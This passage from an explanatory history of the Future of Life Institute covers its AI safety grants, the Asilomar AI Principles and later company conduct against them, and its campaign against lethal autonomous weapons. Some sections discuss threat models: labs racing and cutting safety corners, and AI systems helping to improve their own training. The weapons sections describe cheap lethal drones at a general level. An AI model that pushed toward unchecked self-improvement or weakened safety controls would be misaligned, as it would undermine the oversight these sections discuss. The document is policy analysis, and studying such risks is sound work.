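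Evans won another grant, of $225,000, to study a later idea of Christiano's. The abstract, on the Future of Life Institute's *2018 AGI Safety Grant Program* page, describes a scheme in which a person supervises an AI system with help from the system's previous version. Together they should be able to check work that the person could not check alone, and the process repeats as the system improves. This works only if people can break hard problems into small, mostly independent pieces and delegate them. Evans planned to test that condition by having humans play the part of the AI, since no suitable AI system existed yet.

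The two rounds used about $8 million of the $10 million. Neither FLI's announcements of the grants nor its annual reports for 2015 and 2018 show where the other $2 million went. Some of it may have gone to running costs or other grants, or Musk may have paid less than he pledged. *More Concern From Silicon Valley Donors About the Risks of Artificial Intelligence* names FLI among the funders of the Center for Human-Compatible AI, which Russell opened at Berkeley in 2016, but does not specify whose money FLI used.

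### What difference did the grants make?

The most detailed evaluation is Open Philanthropy's *April 2017 Update on Grant to the Future of Life Institute* (2017). Most of the three-year projects were only about halfway through, so it was an interim judgement. It was also not independent, because much of it rests on the opinions of Daniel Dewey, who had helped FLI run the competition before he joined Open Philanthropy, and Howie Lempel, who had represented Open Philanthropy during the round.

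Dewey thought that four of the 37 projects were especially likely to help the field grow. He thought nine others were promising enough that Open Philanthropy might have funded them itself, and that they were unlikely to have happened without this round. He was less enthusiastic about eight grants to people in the effective altruism movement, which uses evidence and reasoning to look for the most useful ways of doing good, because they would probably have done similar work anyway. He was also less enthusiastic about six policy and strategy projects that Open Philanthropy would probably not have chosen. Dewey had not studied the projects in depth and said he had little confidence in these ratings. By his ratings, about a third of the projects looked promising partway through, which is respectable for a new field and a hurried competition.

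Open Philanthropy had also become more worried that researchers might win grants by relabelling work they already planned to do as safety research. FLI had tried to prevent this by excluding projects that only made AI more capable. But making software more reliable is a normal part of computer science, so reviewers would often struggle to tell a new safety project from one that had only been relabelled.

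FLI counted 43 peer-reviewed papers and 87 workshops by then. The papers show that the researchers were working, but existing projects relabelled for the grants would have produced papers too. The workshop count includes events that grantees only took part in.

The evidence that the round changed other researchers' behaviour is weaker. One grantee, Jacob Steinhardt, used some of the money for a workshop at the 2016 International Conference on Machine Learning, which Open Philanthropy thought had helped the field. Russell persuaded the NSF to include similar language in one of its own calls for proposals, but an NSF official had approached him partly because of the open letter, so the grants may not have influenced that decision. Open Philanthropy also wondered whether the round had encouraged a DARPA programme on AI systems that can explain their decisions, but had no specific evidence that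 it did.

Russell's Berkeley centre may be a more lasting result. Open Philanthropy backed it with $5.5 million, and its collaborators included Selman and Michael Wellman of the University of Michigan, who had both won FLI grants in 2015. The grants may have strengthened their interest in safety, but Russell had argued for this research before he received any of Musk's money.

The effect of Open Philanthropy's own contribution is easier to estimate. About eight of the 37 projects had ranked too low to receive money before it contributed. After a year, six of them were going fairly well and two had made less progress than expected. However, FLI might have funded some of the eight anyway by cutting other grants. Open Philanthropy may also have influenced the choice of projects through its adviser Dario Amodei, who later co-founded the AI company Anthropic. He sat on the review panel and argued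 for 11 proposals at the first stage. Ten went through, probably because of his support, and four of those won grants.

Nobody can make even this rough estimate for Musk's $6 million, because there is no list of what would have happened without it. Interest in AI safety was already rising, and Open Philanthropy was preparing to fund the field. Some researchers might have found money elsewhere a year or two later, while others might never have worked on the subject. One test would be to compare the winners with applicants who narrowly missed out, since both groups were interested enough to apply and about equally strong. But FLI kept the rejected proposals confidential, so outsiders don't know who those applicants were or whether they went on to study AI safety anyway.

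## What do the Asilomar AI Principles say, and did anyone follow them?

The Asilomar AI Principles are 23 short statements about how people should develop and use AI. FLI published them in January 2017 after a meeting at the Asilomar conference centre on the California coast. Thousands of people signed them, including senior researchers at most of the leading AI companies. The principles have no legal force, and several are worded so loosely that it is hard to say what would count as breaking them.

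### The meeting

Asilomar was already famous among scientists. In February 1975 about 140 people, most of them biologists, met there to discuss recombinant DNA (DNA made by joining pieces from different organisms). The year before, some of them had asked colleagues to pause certain experiments until the dangers were clearer. At Asilomar they agreed to resume most of the work, with stricter precautions for riskier experiments, and in 1976 the US National Institutes of Health made similar rules a condition of its grants. FLI met at the same place in 2017, but AI researchers had not paused any work, and no big funder was about to enforce whatever they agreed.

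According to the programme in *Beneficial AI 2017* (Conn, 2017), the winners of FLI's 2015 grants presented their work at a two-day workshop before the main conference, which ran from 5 to 8 January. The attendance list has more than 150 names, about twice as many as in Puerto Rico. Hassabis, Musk and LeCun came, along with Larry Page of Google and Sam Altman, Ilya Sutskever and Dario Amodei of OpenAI. Some of them were competing fiercely with one another a few years later. As in Puerto Rico, FLI posted talks only if the speaker approved.

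### How FLI drew up the list

FLI wanted to find out whether AI researchers shared a vision for the technology. The Future of Life Institute's *A Principled AI Discussion in Asilomar* (2017) describes how the principles were chosen. The organisers read existing reports on AI's opportunities and threats, listed opinions about how to manage it, and merged those that overlapped. They surveyed the guests before the conference and revised the list heavily. At Asilomar, small groups discussed the list and produced new principles, improved wordings and sometimes several competing versions of the same principle. All the participants then voted on every version, and FLI kept only those that at least 90% of them supported.

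Such a high threshold for approval kept the list from being one faction's manifesto. It also rewarded vagueness, because about sixteen objectors could block a principle and the easiest way to win them over was to remove whatever they objected to. In its *FLI January 2017 Newsletter* (2017), the Future of Life Institute openly described the principles as material for discussion and "aspirational goals".

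### The 23 principles

The full text, on the Future of Life Institute's *Asilomar AI Principles* (2017) page, has three groups.

The first five principles cover research issues. Under them, researchers should aim for beneficial intelligence, not "undirected intelligence". Anyone investing in AI should also fund research on making it beneficial, including work in economics, law and ethics. Researchers should talk to policymakers, and should trust and cooperate with one another. Teams should not let competition lower their safety standards.

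**Ethics and values (6–18).** Under these principles, AI systems should be safe throughout their working lives, and people should be able to find out why a system caused harm. If a court uses an autonomous system, a competent human should be able to check its reasoning. Designers share moral responsibility for how people use what they build. Highly autonomous systems should have goals that match human values, and all systems should be compatible with dignity, rights, freedoms and cultural diversity. Two principles cover personal data and liberty, and two call for sharing AI's benefits and the wealth it creates. People should choose which decisions to hand over to machines. Whoever controls very advanced AI should strengthen the civic processes that a healthy society needs. An arms race in autonomous weapons should be avoided.

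Principles 19–23 cover longer-term issues. Under these principles, people should not assume that AI's abilities will stop at some limit. Because advanced AI could profoundly change life on Earth, people should plan for it carefully and work to reduce its risks in proportion to the expected harm. Self-improving systems need strict controls. Superintelligence should serve widely shared ideals and all of humanity, "rather than one state or organization".

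The 2015 open letter mentioned neither extinction nor superintelligence. Two years later, at least 90% of the participants at a larger gathering accepted one principle that names existential risks and another that names superintelligence. They could do this without agreeing that the danger was great, because the principle on existential risks calls for effort in proportion to the expected harm. Someone who thinks the expected harm from superintelligence is close to zero can endorse that principle and do almost nothing.

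Researchers signed as individuals, so their signatures did not commit their employers. But many of them led the research that the principles covered, and four of the principles are specific enough to compare with what the signers and their companies did later.

### Race avoidance

Principle 5, "Race Avoidance", reads: "Teams developing AI systems should actively cooperate to avoid corner-cutting on safety standards." Despite its title, it allows companies to race at any speed if they cooperate to maintain safety standards.

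A model by Stuart Armstrong, Bostrom and Carl Shulman, all of whom were at Asilomar, shows why races are worrying. (The Future of Humanity Institute mentioned its recent reports on race dynamics when it described Bostrom's talk there.) Each team in the model has some level of ability and chooses how careful to be about safety, and being careful slows it down. The fastest team wins, and the less careful it was, the more likely its system is to cause a disaster. A team that is slightly behind can therefore win by being less careful, and the leader, knowing this, has a reason to be less careful too. Principle 4 calls for transparency between developers, but in the model the danger increases as teams know more about each other's abilities. Transparency might help if developers share safety methods, but perhaps not if they share news of who is ahead.

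To show that a company had broken principle 5, one would need evidence that it skipped a safety step because of a rival or refused to cooperate. Such evidence is rare, since companies seldom explain why they skipped something. In April 2025, however, OpenAI revised its Preparedness Framework, the company's rules for handling dangerous capabilities. The revised version explicitly allows OpenAI to relax its requirements if a competitor releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI promised to announce any such change and to remain more careful than the competitor, but this is still a plan for what to do once cooperation has failed. In July 2025 xAI, the company of Elon Musk, who had signed the principles, released its model Grok 4 without a safety report, and researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic criticised it publicly.

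OpenAI and Anthropic also cooperated in the summer of 2025, when they ran their own safety tests on each other's models and published the results, including unflattering ones. They followed the wording of principle 5 about as closely as anyone has.

Some of the people doing the work seem dissatisfied. *Pacing the Frontier*, a copy saved by the GitHub user akrolsmir (2026) of the signatories to a public statement by AI company employees, lists 1,134 people as of 28 July 2026. Anthropic employed 533 of them, OpenAI 330, Google 191 and Meta 62. Nearly a quarter signed anonymously, perhaps because they were nervous about their employers. Employees of rival companies agreed on the statement, but they were not speaking for those companies, which set the schedules.

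### An arms race in autonomous weapons

Principle 18 reads in full, "An arms race in lethal autonomous weapons should be avoided." It does not specify who should avoid the race, and it does not ban the weapons, so a country could build them for years and claim that it was not in an arms race. No company could break the principle alone, though one could make a race more likely.

By that looser standard, signatories' companies have moved away from the principles. In February 2025 Google dropped its 2018 promise not to develop AI for weapons. Hassabis, who had signed the principles, co-wrote the post explaining the new policy, which mentioned a global competition for leadership in AI. That summer the US Department of Defense awarded Google, OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI contracts worth up to $200 million each. The contracts covered many uses of AI, so they do not show that any of the four was building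 autonomous weapons.

In February 2026 the Defense Department, by then renamed the Department of War, gave Anthropic an ultimatum over its refusal to allow its models to be used in fully autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans. Anthropic still refused. It argued that today's models are too unreliable for such weapons, so its objection to them might not apply to a more reliable model. Tegmark responded that people's safety should not depend on a company's internal policy, and asked lawmakers to put such limits into law.

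Governments had not agreed on any limit by September 2026, more than nine years after Asilomar. That month, according to the Future of Life Institute, ministers and UN officials at a forum in New York were still calling for treaty negotiations to start.

### No assumed limits

Principle 19, "Capability Caution", warns against "strong assumptions regarding upper limits on future AI capabilities" because experts disagree. Dan Weld, a computer scientist at the University of Washington, signed and said that as a scientist he had to agree, but the principle bothered him because he thought it implied that superhuman AI was coming very soon. He was far more worried about job losses, or a terrorist using AI to kill people. Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist at the University of Louisville, wanted to go further. He argued that safety researchers should assume AI will become as capable as possible,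 just as cryptographers plan for the worst case, and that no harm would be done if they turned out to be wrong.

Yampolskiy's version is much stronger than the principle, which doesn't tell anyone to assume the maximum. Overestimating AI could also do harm. A cryptographer who overestimates an attacker usually ends up with a longer key, but a government that prepares only for superintelligence may neglect the problems on Weld's list.

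A person breaks principle 19 by insisting that AI can never do some important thing, or by making plans that depend on such a limit. LeCun, who ran AI research at Facebook when the principles came out, has argued for years that large language models will not reach human-level intelligence. This doesn't break the principle, because he expects other methods to get there. The companies have had little difficulty following it, since a company raising money for AI has good reason not to assume a limit on what AI can do. In 2025 Meta, as Facebook's parent company is now called, named its main AI group Meta Superintelligence Labs.

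FLI later took a much stricter position than the 2017 principles. Principle 23, "Common Good", allowed the development of superintelligence if it served everyone. FLI's 2025 statement calls for a ban on developing it until there is strong public support and broad scientific agreement that it can be done safely.

### Systems that improve themselves

Under Principle 22, AI systems "designed to recursively self-improve or self-replicate" in ways that could make them rapidly better or more numerous "must be subject to strict safety and control measures", but are not banned. The participants evidently took this principle seriously, since it is one of only three of the 23 that use the word "must".

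Principle 22 is weak because it covers only systems "designed to" improve themselves recursively. Gizmodo, reporting on the principles in 2017, explained recursive self-improvement as a program repeatedly rewriting its own source code. Later systems fit that description less neatly. In May 2025 Google DeepMind announced AlphaEvolve, a system that uses language models to write and test programs. One of its programs made part of the training of Google's Gemini models 23% faster and cut total training time by 1%. AlphaEvolve runs on Gemini, so it had slightly improved the process that produces its own successors. In February 2026 OpenAI described GPT-5.3-Codex as its first model to have been instrumental in creating itself, because engineers had used early versions to find bugs in its training and manage its release. People still directed the work in both cases. A company could plausibly say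 that it had designed a coding tool and that principle 22 did not apply.

Principle 22 can't be enforced as written because it has no threshold and no list of measures. OpenAI's 2025 framework supplies a version of both. It rates self-improvement "Critical" if, for several months, AI makes a generation's worth of progress in a fifth of the time it took in 2024. OpenAI should then halt further development until it has specified adequate safeguards. This is much more useful than principle 22, because an outsider could argue about whether the company had reached the threshold. But OpenAI wrote the threshold, does the measuring and can revise the document, as it did in April 2025.

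### Who took the principles up

The clearest official uptake was in California, where the assemblyman Kevin Kiley introduced a resolution supporting the principles as "guiding values" for AI and for public policy. The resolution had 73 sponsors and passed the Assembly in June and the Senate on 30 August, according to the California Legislature's *Relative to the 23 Asilomar AI Principles* (2018). FLI's famous signatories clearly helped to persuade Kiley, who told Techwire that the heads of AI at Facebook, Google and Apple had signed the principles and that Musk and Hawking had endorsed them.

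The Future of Life Institute's *State of California Endorses Asilomar AI Principles* (2018) called the state's endorsement "legislation" and a historic step. The endorsement was a concurrent resolution, a formal statement of the legislature's opinion, and FLI conceded in the same announcement that the principles did not establish enforceable policies.

California legislators tried to endorse the principles again in 2023. The Assembly voted 74 to 0 in favour, according to the California Legislature's *Relative to the 23 Asilomar AI Principles* (2023), but the resolution died in a Senate committee. Little was at stake, and an earlier analysis, the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *23 Asilomar AI Principles* (2023), recorded no support or opposition from any organisation, including FLI. Legislators agreed on values much more easily than on anything that would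 cost money or constrain somebody. The analysis lists four related bills from that year that would have created duties or new offices. Two had stalled in committee, the sponsor of another had postponed it, and only a bill for an inventory of the state's own high-risk systems was still advancing.

Asilomar's influence on the OECD, a group of mostly wealthy countries, is harder to trace. The OECD adopted its own AI principles in May 2019, and they have a lot in common with Asilomar's, including that AI should be safe, transparent and accountable, and should respect human rights. But dozens of companies, governments and charities had published similar lists by then, so the overlap could have come from any of them or from none. The OECD's five principles also don't include the ideas that set the Asilomar list apart, on arms races, self-improvement and superintelligence. The Asilomar text may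 still have had some influence, since experts in the field knew it.

FLI has described the principles as "the most widely adopted effort of their kind", where "adopted" seems to mean signed. The California Legislature's resolution *23 Asilomar AI Principles* (2023) counts 1,797 AI and robotics researchers and 3,923 other people, a total of 5,720. FLI's counter still showed that total after its superintelligence statement came out in 2025. FLI itself quoted principle 20 in the 2023 pause letter. Berke, Herzog and colleagues (2026) produced a separate set, *The Asilomar Principles for Governing AI Applications in Nuclear and Biological Security*, after another meeting at the same place.

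### The critics

The most common complaint is vagueness. Mind Matters' *Asilomar AI Principles* (2021) dismissed the list as "a few vague ethical aspirations" in the service of top-down control. Mind Matters belongs to the Discovery Institute, a think tank best known for promoting intelligent design. Its two criticisms don't fit together well, because a list without a regulator does not control anyone. Aguirre defended the loose wording to Gizmodo. He hoped people would interpret "beneficial intelligence" in many ways, because the important thing was for developers to think about the consequences of their tools as well as making them faster and stronger.

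That is a fair defence of a document meant to start a conversation, but it works less well for value alignment. Patrick Lin, a philosopher who attended, said there had been a lot of talk at Asilomar about aligning AI with human values and little about what those values were. Bill Hibbard, a researcher at the University of Wisconsin, similarly pointed out that people have conflicting interests and disagree about what a healthy society is. Somebody therefore has to decide whose view an AI system follows.

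Hibbard (2017), in *The Asilomar AI Principles Should Include Transparency About the Purpose and Means*, explained why he would not sign. He objected that the list requires explanations after an AI system has caused harm or taken part in a court's decision, but the public could be manipulated without noticing any harm. He wanted companies to disclose what every advanced system was for and how it worked. He also thought the list should have covered economic and political arms races, in which the winners use AI to get rich or steer public opinion. He answered the objection that openness would help bad actors by arguing that they would need huge amounts of data and computing power, and that governments could detect them by their use of these resources. Regulators later adopted a version of this idea when they set thresholds for training compute.

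Gizmodo pointed out that developers could violate the principles without consequences. Lin replied that norms work even without legal penalties. He cited the Ottawa Treaty against anti-personnel landmines, which the United States never joined but, he said, obeyed for fear of condemnation. His example is weaker now. The United States approved sending such mines to Ukraine in November 2024, and in 2025 Finland, Poland and the three Baltic states began withdrawing from the treaty because they were worried about Russia. The norm had restrained these countries when they had little to lose by following it. AI companies under pressure from a rival are in a similar position, and OpenAI's clause about competitors suggests that they recognize this.

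Hibbard had been a guest in Puerto Rico but not at Asilomar, and he complained that he and two like-minded colleagues could have argued for transparency if FLI had invited them. Three more guests would hardly have changed the outcome, because Hibbard's principle would also have needed 90% support, and many of the guests worked for companies that depend on trade secrets. One participant told FLI that the mixture of technologists, economists and ethicists was unlike any other AI conference. The guests also included the heads of the American Civil Liberties Union and of Human Rights Watch's arms division, and two critics of the technology industry, Kate Crawford and Meredith Whittaker. But most of the guests worked in North America or Europe, and FLI chose them all, so the 90% threshold measured agreement only within the group it had selected.

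### Back to Puerto Rico

FLI held a third conference, Beneficial AGI 2019, in Puerto Rico that January. Other organisations were by then running many meetings on current and near-future AI, so FLI focused on AGI, as it had with its 2018 grants. It wanted guests to discuss the future they would like AGI to bring about as well as the disasters to prevent. FLI credits the 2015 conference with an open letter and the 2017 conference with the principles, but says only that the 2019 meeting was held "to facilitate discussion".

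## What was the institute's case against autonomous weapons?

FLI argued that autonomous weapons would become cheap weapons of mass destruction, and that governments should ban them before an arms race began. It made this case in open letters in 2015 and 2017, in a pledge in 2018, and in *Slaughterbots*, a short film that reached far more people than the letters. Armies have since used small drones in enormous numbers, but people still choose most of the targets, so FLI's prediction has only partly come true.

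### What counts as an autonomous weapon

Russell (2022), who led much of the campaign, compared a weapon that chooses its own targets to a chess program. Neither the programmer nor the person who starts the program knows which piece it will capture, because that depends on positions that haven't arisen yet. Similarly, a weapon's target may depend on what its camera sees after the operator has sent it off.

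Real systems are harder to classify. Many warships carry a gun that can detect an incoming missile and shoot it down by itself, because a sailor would react too slowly. FLI did not want to ban these guns, even though they are autonomous. Conn (2018), in *About the LAWS Pledge*, explained that systems that only defend against other weapons don't count as lethal autonomous weapons, since "lethal" implies killing a human. But some of these guns can also shoot at aircraft with people inside.

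Israel's Harpy is a loitering munition, a flying bomb that circles over an area until it detects a radar signal, then dives at the source. Its operator chooses the area and the type of target, but not the particular radar. Although the target is a machine, the radar's crew may be beside it.

When Russell listed the existing technology that an assassin's drone would need, he named the Skydio, a consumer drone that follows its owner down a ski slope and films her, according to Breaking Defense's *Genocide Swarms & Assassin Drones* (2019). A ban on weapons would leave most of that technology on sale.

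Governments disagreed about the definition too. Scharre and Horowitz (2014), in *Paul Scharre and Michael Horowitz on Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems*, pointed out that homing torpedoes have had some autonomy since the Second World War, and asked whether those were killer robots. At a UN meeting the next year, some participants argued that existing weapons already qualified as autonomous, while Britain maintained that such weapons "do not and may never" exist, as CNAS (2015) reported. (CNAS, the Center for a New American Security, is a Washington think tank.)

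FLI's 2015 letter called for a ban on "offensive autonomous weapons beyond meaningful human control". Roughly, a person has meaningful control if she knows enough about the target and its surroundings to judge the attack, and can still prevent it. An officer who approves a computer's suggestions every two seconds has only nominal control. But nobody has settled how much time or information is enough, so FLI paid Roff to study the question. The word "offensive" is also hard to apply, since an army can use the same drone to seize a village or to defend one.

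### Two letters and a pledge

The 2015 letter was Russell's idea, according to GBH's *Researchers warn against autonomous weapons arms race* (2015). Human Rights Watch had recruited him two years earlier, warning that robots might mistake children with toy guns for soldiers. Russell came to think that this emphasis on accidents was a strategic mistake. He was more worried about weapons that killed exactly the people their users wanted to kill. In 2015 he put this argument to diplomats in Geneva, hoping to appeal to their countries' self-interest, but the American and British delegations were unmoved. He and his allies decided that presentations were not enough.

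Russell and Toby Walsh, an AI researcher at the University of New South Wales, announced the letter on 28 July 2015 at IJCAI in Buenos Aires. Tegmark (2015) wrote in *Open letter on AI weapons* that FLI had "helped organize" it. FLI also hosted the letter and checked the signatures. More than 1,700 AI and robotics researchers had signed by the time of the announcement. Russell later counted 4,667, plus nearly 27,000 other signatories.

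The Future of Life Institute's *Autonomous Weapons Open Letter* (2015) argues that if one major military power pushes ahead with AI weapons, its rivals will follow. It predicts that because the weapons need no rare materials, every significant power will be able to mass-produce them cheaply, and they will become "the Kalashnikovs of tomorrow". It expects them to eventually reach the black market, and then terrorists, dictators and warlords. The signatories also worried that such weapons would damage their field by turning the public against AI in general.

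Walsh was a key organiser of the 2017 letter. According to the Future of Life Institute's press release *Killer robots* (2017), 116 founders of AI and robotics firms from 26 countries signed it. They included Musk, Hassabis, Suleyman, Hinton and Bengio. Their signatures carried a different sort of weight from academics' because their firms were building technology that armies might want.

In the Future of Life Institute's *An Open Letter to the United Nations Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons* (2017), the founders added two dangers to the 2015 list. Autonomous weapons could fight faster than people can comprehend, and somebody could hack them. The founders never used the word "ban" in the letter and only implored governments to "find a way to protect us all from these dangers". The press release did ask for a ban, a difference that Fortune (2017) noted.

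In July 2018 FLI began asking companies and individuals, as well as governments, to act. At IJCAI in Stockholm, Tegmark announced a pledge not to take part in or support the development, manufacture, trade or use of lethal autonomous weapons. There is no penalty for breaking it. More than 160 companies and organisations and 2,400 individuals had signed. Google DeepMind signed as a company, whereas the researchers who endorsed the Asilomar principles had committed only themselves.

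The pledge also put a moral argument ahead of the practical one. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Lethal Autonomous Weapons Pledge*, machines should not make decisions to kill "for which others – or nobody – will be culpable". This argument covers far more weapons than Russell's. It applies to autonomous tanks, for instance, though Russell told Breaking Defense that he was "not too worried" about swarms of them, because they would be too expensive for terrorists and too big to hide.

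### What the argument depends on

The practical case has five premises, and some are stronger than others.

The weapons would be cheap, because they need no crew and could be tiny. Russell imagined a quadcopter, smaller than a tin of shoe polish, that could kill someone at close range with three grams of explosive. A shipping container might hold a million of them.

The most important premise is that autonomous weapons would also be scalable. A thousand piloted drones need about a thousand pilots to attack at once, but one person can launch a thousand drones, or a million, if they choose their own targets. Russell thought this made them weapons of mass destruction by any sensible definition. Unlike nuclear weapons, they would let a war grow from ten deaths to a hundred thousand without crossing any obvious threshold.

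Autonomous weapons would be hard to trace. In *Why we really should ban autonomous weapons*, Walsh, Russell and Tegmark warn that cheap micro-robots could "anonymously kill thousands". A drone that flies itself does not need a radio signal that leads back to its operator. If the victims don't know whom to blame, they can't threaten to retaliate, so deterrence fails.

The institute argued that autonomous weapons could let an attacker kill particular groups of people. A nuclear bomb kills everyone nearby, but someone could program a swarm to kill only the men in a city, or only one ethnic group. Greater precision therefore doesn't prevent a massacre if the person choosing the targets wants one.

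The last premise is that a ban would work, as the ban on biological weapons did. In 1966 a group of American scientists warned President Johnson that biological weapons would one day be cheap and widespread. President Nixon became convinced that they made the United States less safe, and gave them up in 1969. Britain helped start negotiations on the treaty that followed. Tegmark also compared autonomous weapons to biological weapons when he announced the 2018 pledge.

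This is the weakest of the five. Germs are slow and unpredictable, and they can infect the army that releases them, so generals gave up little of military value. An autonomous weapon that can keep fighting after the enemy jams its radio is much harder to give up. The Soviet Union also signed the biological weapons treaty, then secretly ran a huge programme for years. The treaty helped make biological weapons shameful, and almost no government now admits to wanting them, but its record is more mixed than the letter's signatories suggested.

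### Slaughterbots

Russell thought that news stories about killer robots, routinely illustrated with pictures of the Terminator, made the subject look like science fiction. He and FLI responded in 2017 with a science fiction film, *Slaughterbots*. FLI paid for it, the British company Space Digital produced it, and Stewart Sugg directed it from a script by Matt Wood.

In the film, which lasts about eight minutes, an arms company's chief executive stages a product launch for a drone that fits in his palm. The drone finds a dummy's face and fires a small explosive charge into the forehead. He tells his audience that a $25 million order is enough to kill half a city. Unknown attackers then use the drones to murder members of one party in the US Congress, and later student activists. Russell appears at the end to warn that the film shows only what happens when people combine and miniaturise technology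 that already exists.

The separate parts of the drone in the film already existed, but the complete weapon did not. It would have to fly indoors, recognise a face while moving, coordinate with other drones and carry enough explosive to penetrate a skull. In 2017 a US military research programme had a flying machine weighing less than 30 grams, but turbulence from its own rotors upset it near walls. Nobody had drones that worked together as smoothly as those in the film.

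The explosive was more realistic. In 2018 a Swiss government centre fired a three-gram charge at a model head and concluded that a person would be very unlikely to survive. Russell later told Breaking Defense that the Swiss had "made some to see if they would work", but the test did not show that a drone could find its victim.

FLI and Russell showed the film in Geneva during UN talks, at an event hosted by the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots (Common Dreams, 2017). The Russian ambassador angrily told Russell that such weapons could not exist for another 25 or 30 years, but some of Russell's AI colleagues thought the chief executive's presentation was real.

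*Slaughterbots* had more than two million views within six weeks. FLI now claims over 100 million, including copies on other channels. Russell was pleased that stills from the film began to replace images of the Terminator in news articles.

A sequel, *Slaughterbots – if human: kill()*, followed on 30 November 2021, shortly before a UN conference on conventional weapons. According to Jones (2021), in *Special Newsletter*, it depicts a future in which autonomous weapons have spread well beyond armies. It has had over 10 million views, according to FLI's history page. FLI released another video, *Slaughterbots and the urgent fight to stop them*, in March 2025.

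### Scharre's objections

The best-known critic of *Slaughterbots* was Paul Scharre, a former US Army Ranger at CNAS who had helped write the Pentagon's policy on autonomous weapons. In the opening of a December 2017 article in the engineering magazine IEEE Spectrum, he called the film effective propaganda but a miserable failure as an argument. CNAS's *Why You Shouldn't Fear 'Slaughterbots'* (2017) reprints that opening.

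Scharre agreed that the technology existed. He objected to four other assumptions, which Mind Matters' *Slaughterbots* (2018) quotes:

- Governments will mass-produce tiny lethal drones as weapons of mass destruction.
- No effective defence against them exists.
- Governments can't keep military-grade weapons away from terrorists.
- Terrorists can carry out large, coordinated attacks.

Scharre thought the film's assumptions ranged from questionable to "completely fanciful". The US government was already working on ways to shoot down, jam and trap small drones, and chicken wire would stop the ones in the film. But the film also shows larger drones blowing holes in walls to let the small ones in. In response, Scharre proposed adding more layers of defence.

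Scharre also thought no treaty would stop terrorists, who could already turn hobby drones into crude autonomous weapons. He was unsure whether a ban would even cover the drones in the film, since they distinguish quite well between their targets and everybody else.

Russell, Aguirre, Conn and Tegmark replied in the same magazine in January 2018, and a blog post, *The Perils Of Loitering Ord(i)nances* (2018), reprints long extracts. They pointed out that a small lethal drone, the American Switchblade, was already in mass production. Switchblade still needed a radio link to its operator, but the Pentagon was trying to make drones less dependent on such links. Fighter jets had also released a swarm of 103 small, unarmed drones in a 2016 test, and the four writers could not see why reconnaissance alone would need so many. That inference is weak, because a swarm could also act as decoys or jam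 radar.

They used the Blitz to answer Scharre's point about defences. The British in 1940 had as strong a motive as anyone to stop bombers. Yet after nine months and 40,000 German sorties, their countermeasures were at most 1.5% effective, slightly worse than at the start. The example shows that wanting a defence doesn't produce one quickly. But British defences improved, and by late August 1944 guns and fighters were destroying most of the V-1 flying bombs Germany launched. Either side could have used this history, depending on whether four years seems a long time to wait for an effective defence.

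In their reply, the four also challenged Scharre on terrorism. They expected mass-produced drones to cost less than an AK-47, and estimated that ISIS's 2015 budget, about $2 billion, could have bought millions of them. That budget would have covered two million drones at $1,000 each, but left nothing for fighters or fuel.

Russell agreed with Scharre that nobody can find everyone who builds a few drones in a garage. But he told Breaking Defense that a treaty would prevent open mass production, and that inspectors could look for secret factories, as they do for chemical weapons. Scharre's point, though correct, therefore does not refute the case for a ban. They mainly disagreed about whether states would build huge arsenals of small autonomous weapons, and whether defences would keep up.

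### The case for autonomy

Armies have practical reasons to want these weapons. An autonomous drone doesn't need a link to a pilot, which an enemy could jam. Autonomous weapons can also react faster than people, and a few soldiers could send many of them into battle. Scharre predicted in 2014 that robot swarms would give armies "greater mass, coordination, intelligence and speed", in a report quoted by The Nation (2024). But he also saw a danger in that speed, and in an interview with the careers charity 80,000 Hours he compared it to automated stock trading, where programs have caused sudden crashes before anyone could intervene. Automated armies might start a "flash war" in the same way.

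Some people also make a moral case for autonomy. Waldman, in *How killer robots will save us all*, argued that people fear a malfunctioning robot but overlook the civilians who die because soldiers make bad decisions. If software makes fewer mistakes, requiring a human to decide leads to more deaths. American and British diplomats made a similar argument in Geneva.

Russell replied that fewer civilian deaths per attack could still mean more deaths overall if armies attacked more often. If autonomous weapons halved the number of civilians killed per attack, but armies attacked three times as often because attacking had become cheap and safe for them, civilian deaths would rise by half. The 2015 signatories similarly worried that governments might be more willing to go to war if they risked fewer of their own soldiers. Both are guesses about how governments will behave, and fewer mistakes per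 attack would still be a benefit if the number of attacks stayed the same.

A partial ban might keep some of the benefits. In late 2019 Tegmark invited supporters and opponents of autonomous weapons to his house near Boston, where they discussed banning only those below a certain weight and explosive payload. The St Petersburg Declaration of 1868, which banned exploding projectiles under 400 grams, was a precedent. Such a ban would have let major powers keep their autonomous submarines and tanks, but not swarms of small weapons. Russell thought this was better than nothing but feared it would make people accept machines deciding whom to kill.

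### What recent wars have shown

FLI has been more accurate than Scharre about production and how long defences would take, though Scharre has so far been right about terrorists. Nobody has yet tested the claim that one person could launch a massacre, because most drones still need a pilot.

Cheap lethal drones are now a normal weapon of war. *Drone WMDs Don't Need Any New Technology*, a recent essay on a rationalist forum, puts the price of an armed drone at $500 and attributes 80% of casualties in the war in Ukraine to drones. Ukrainian officials give similar estimates. They have an interest in promoting their country's drone industry, but few observers doubt that drones cause most of the losses. Russia and Ukraine each build millions of them. Most are larger than those in *Slaughterbots*, and the two armies bought them to fight each other, not as the weapons of mass destruction that Scharre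 doubted governments would make.

His remark about chicken wire has held up. Both armies have hung nets over miles of road, and jamming brings down many drones. But engineers responded to jamming by controlling drones through long optical fibres, which can't be jammed, or by adding software that steers the drone through the end of its flight if it loses contact with the pilot. Jamming, one of Scharre's examples of a defence, has therefore given both armies a reason to make their drones more autonomous. Naked Capitalism's *Coffee Break* (2025) predicted that the pressure for speed would eventually push armies to let AI decide when to fire.

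Some drones may already select targets by themselves. In June 2025 Ukrainian military intelligence described a Russian drone, the V2U, that could search for and select targets without human help, although Ukraine's account of an enemy weapon calls for some caution. Russell cited a 2021 UN report as evidence that Turkish Kargu-2 drones had autonomously hunted retreating fighters in Libya, but the report left it unclear whether the drones were working autonomously during the attack, or whether they killed anyone.

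The closest real event to the film's surprise attack came in June 2025, when Ukraine smuggled 117 drones into Russia in trucks and launched them at air bases. The drones damaged or destroyed dozens of aircraft worth billions of dollars. The Combating Terrorism Center's *Moving Targets* stresses that the technology was commercial and available to anyone. But Ukraine had spent more than a year on the plan, and President Zelensky said that each drone had its own operator. The attack therefore supports FLI's claims about low cost and surprise, but it doesn't show that a handful of people could do the same.

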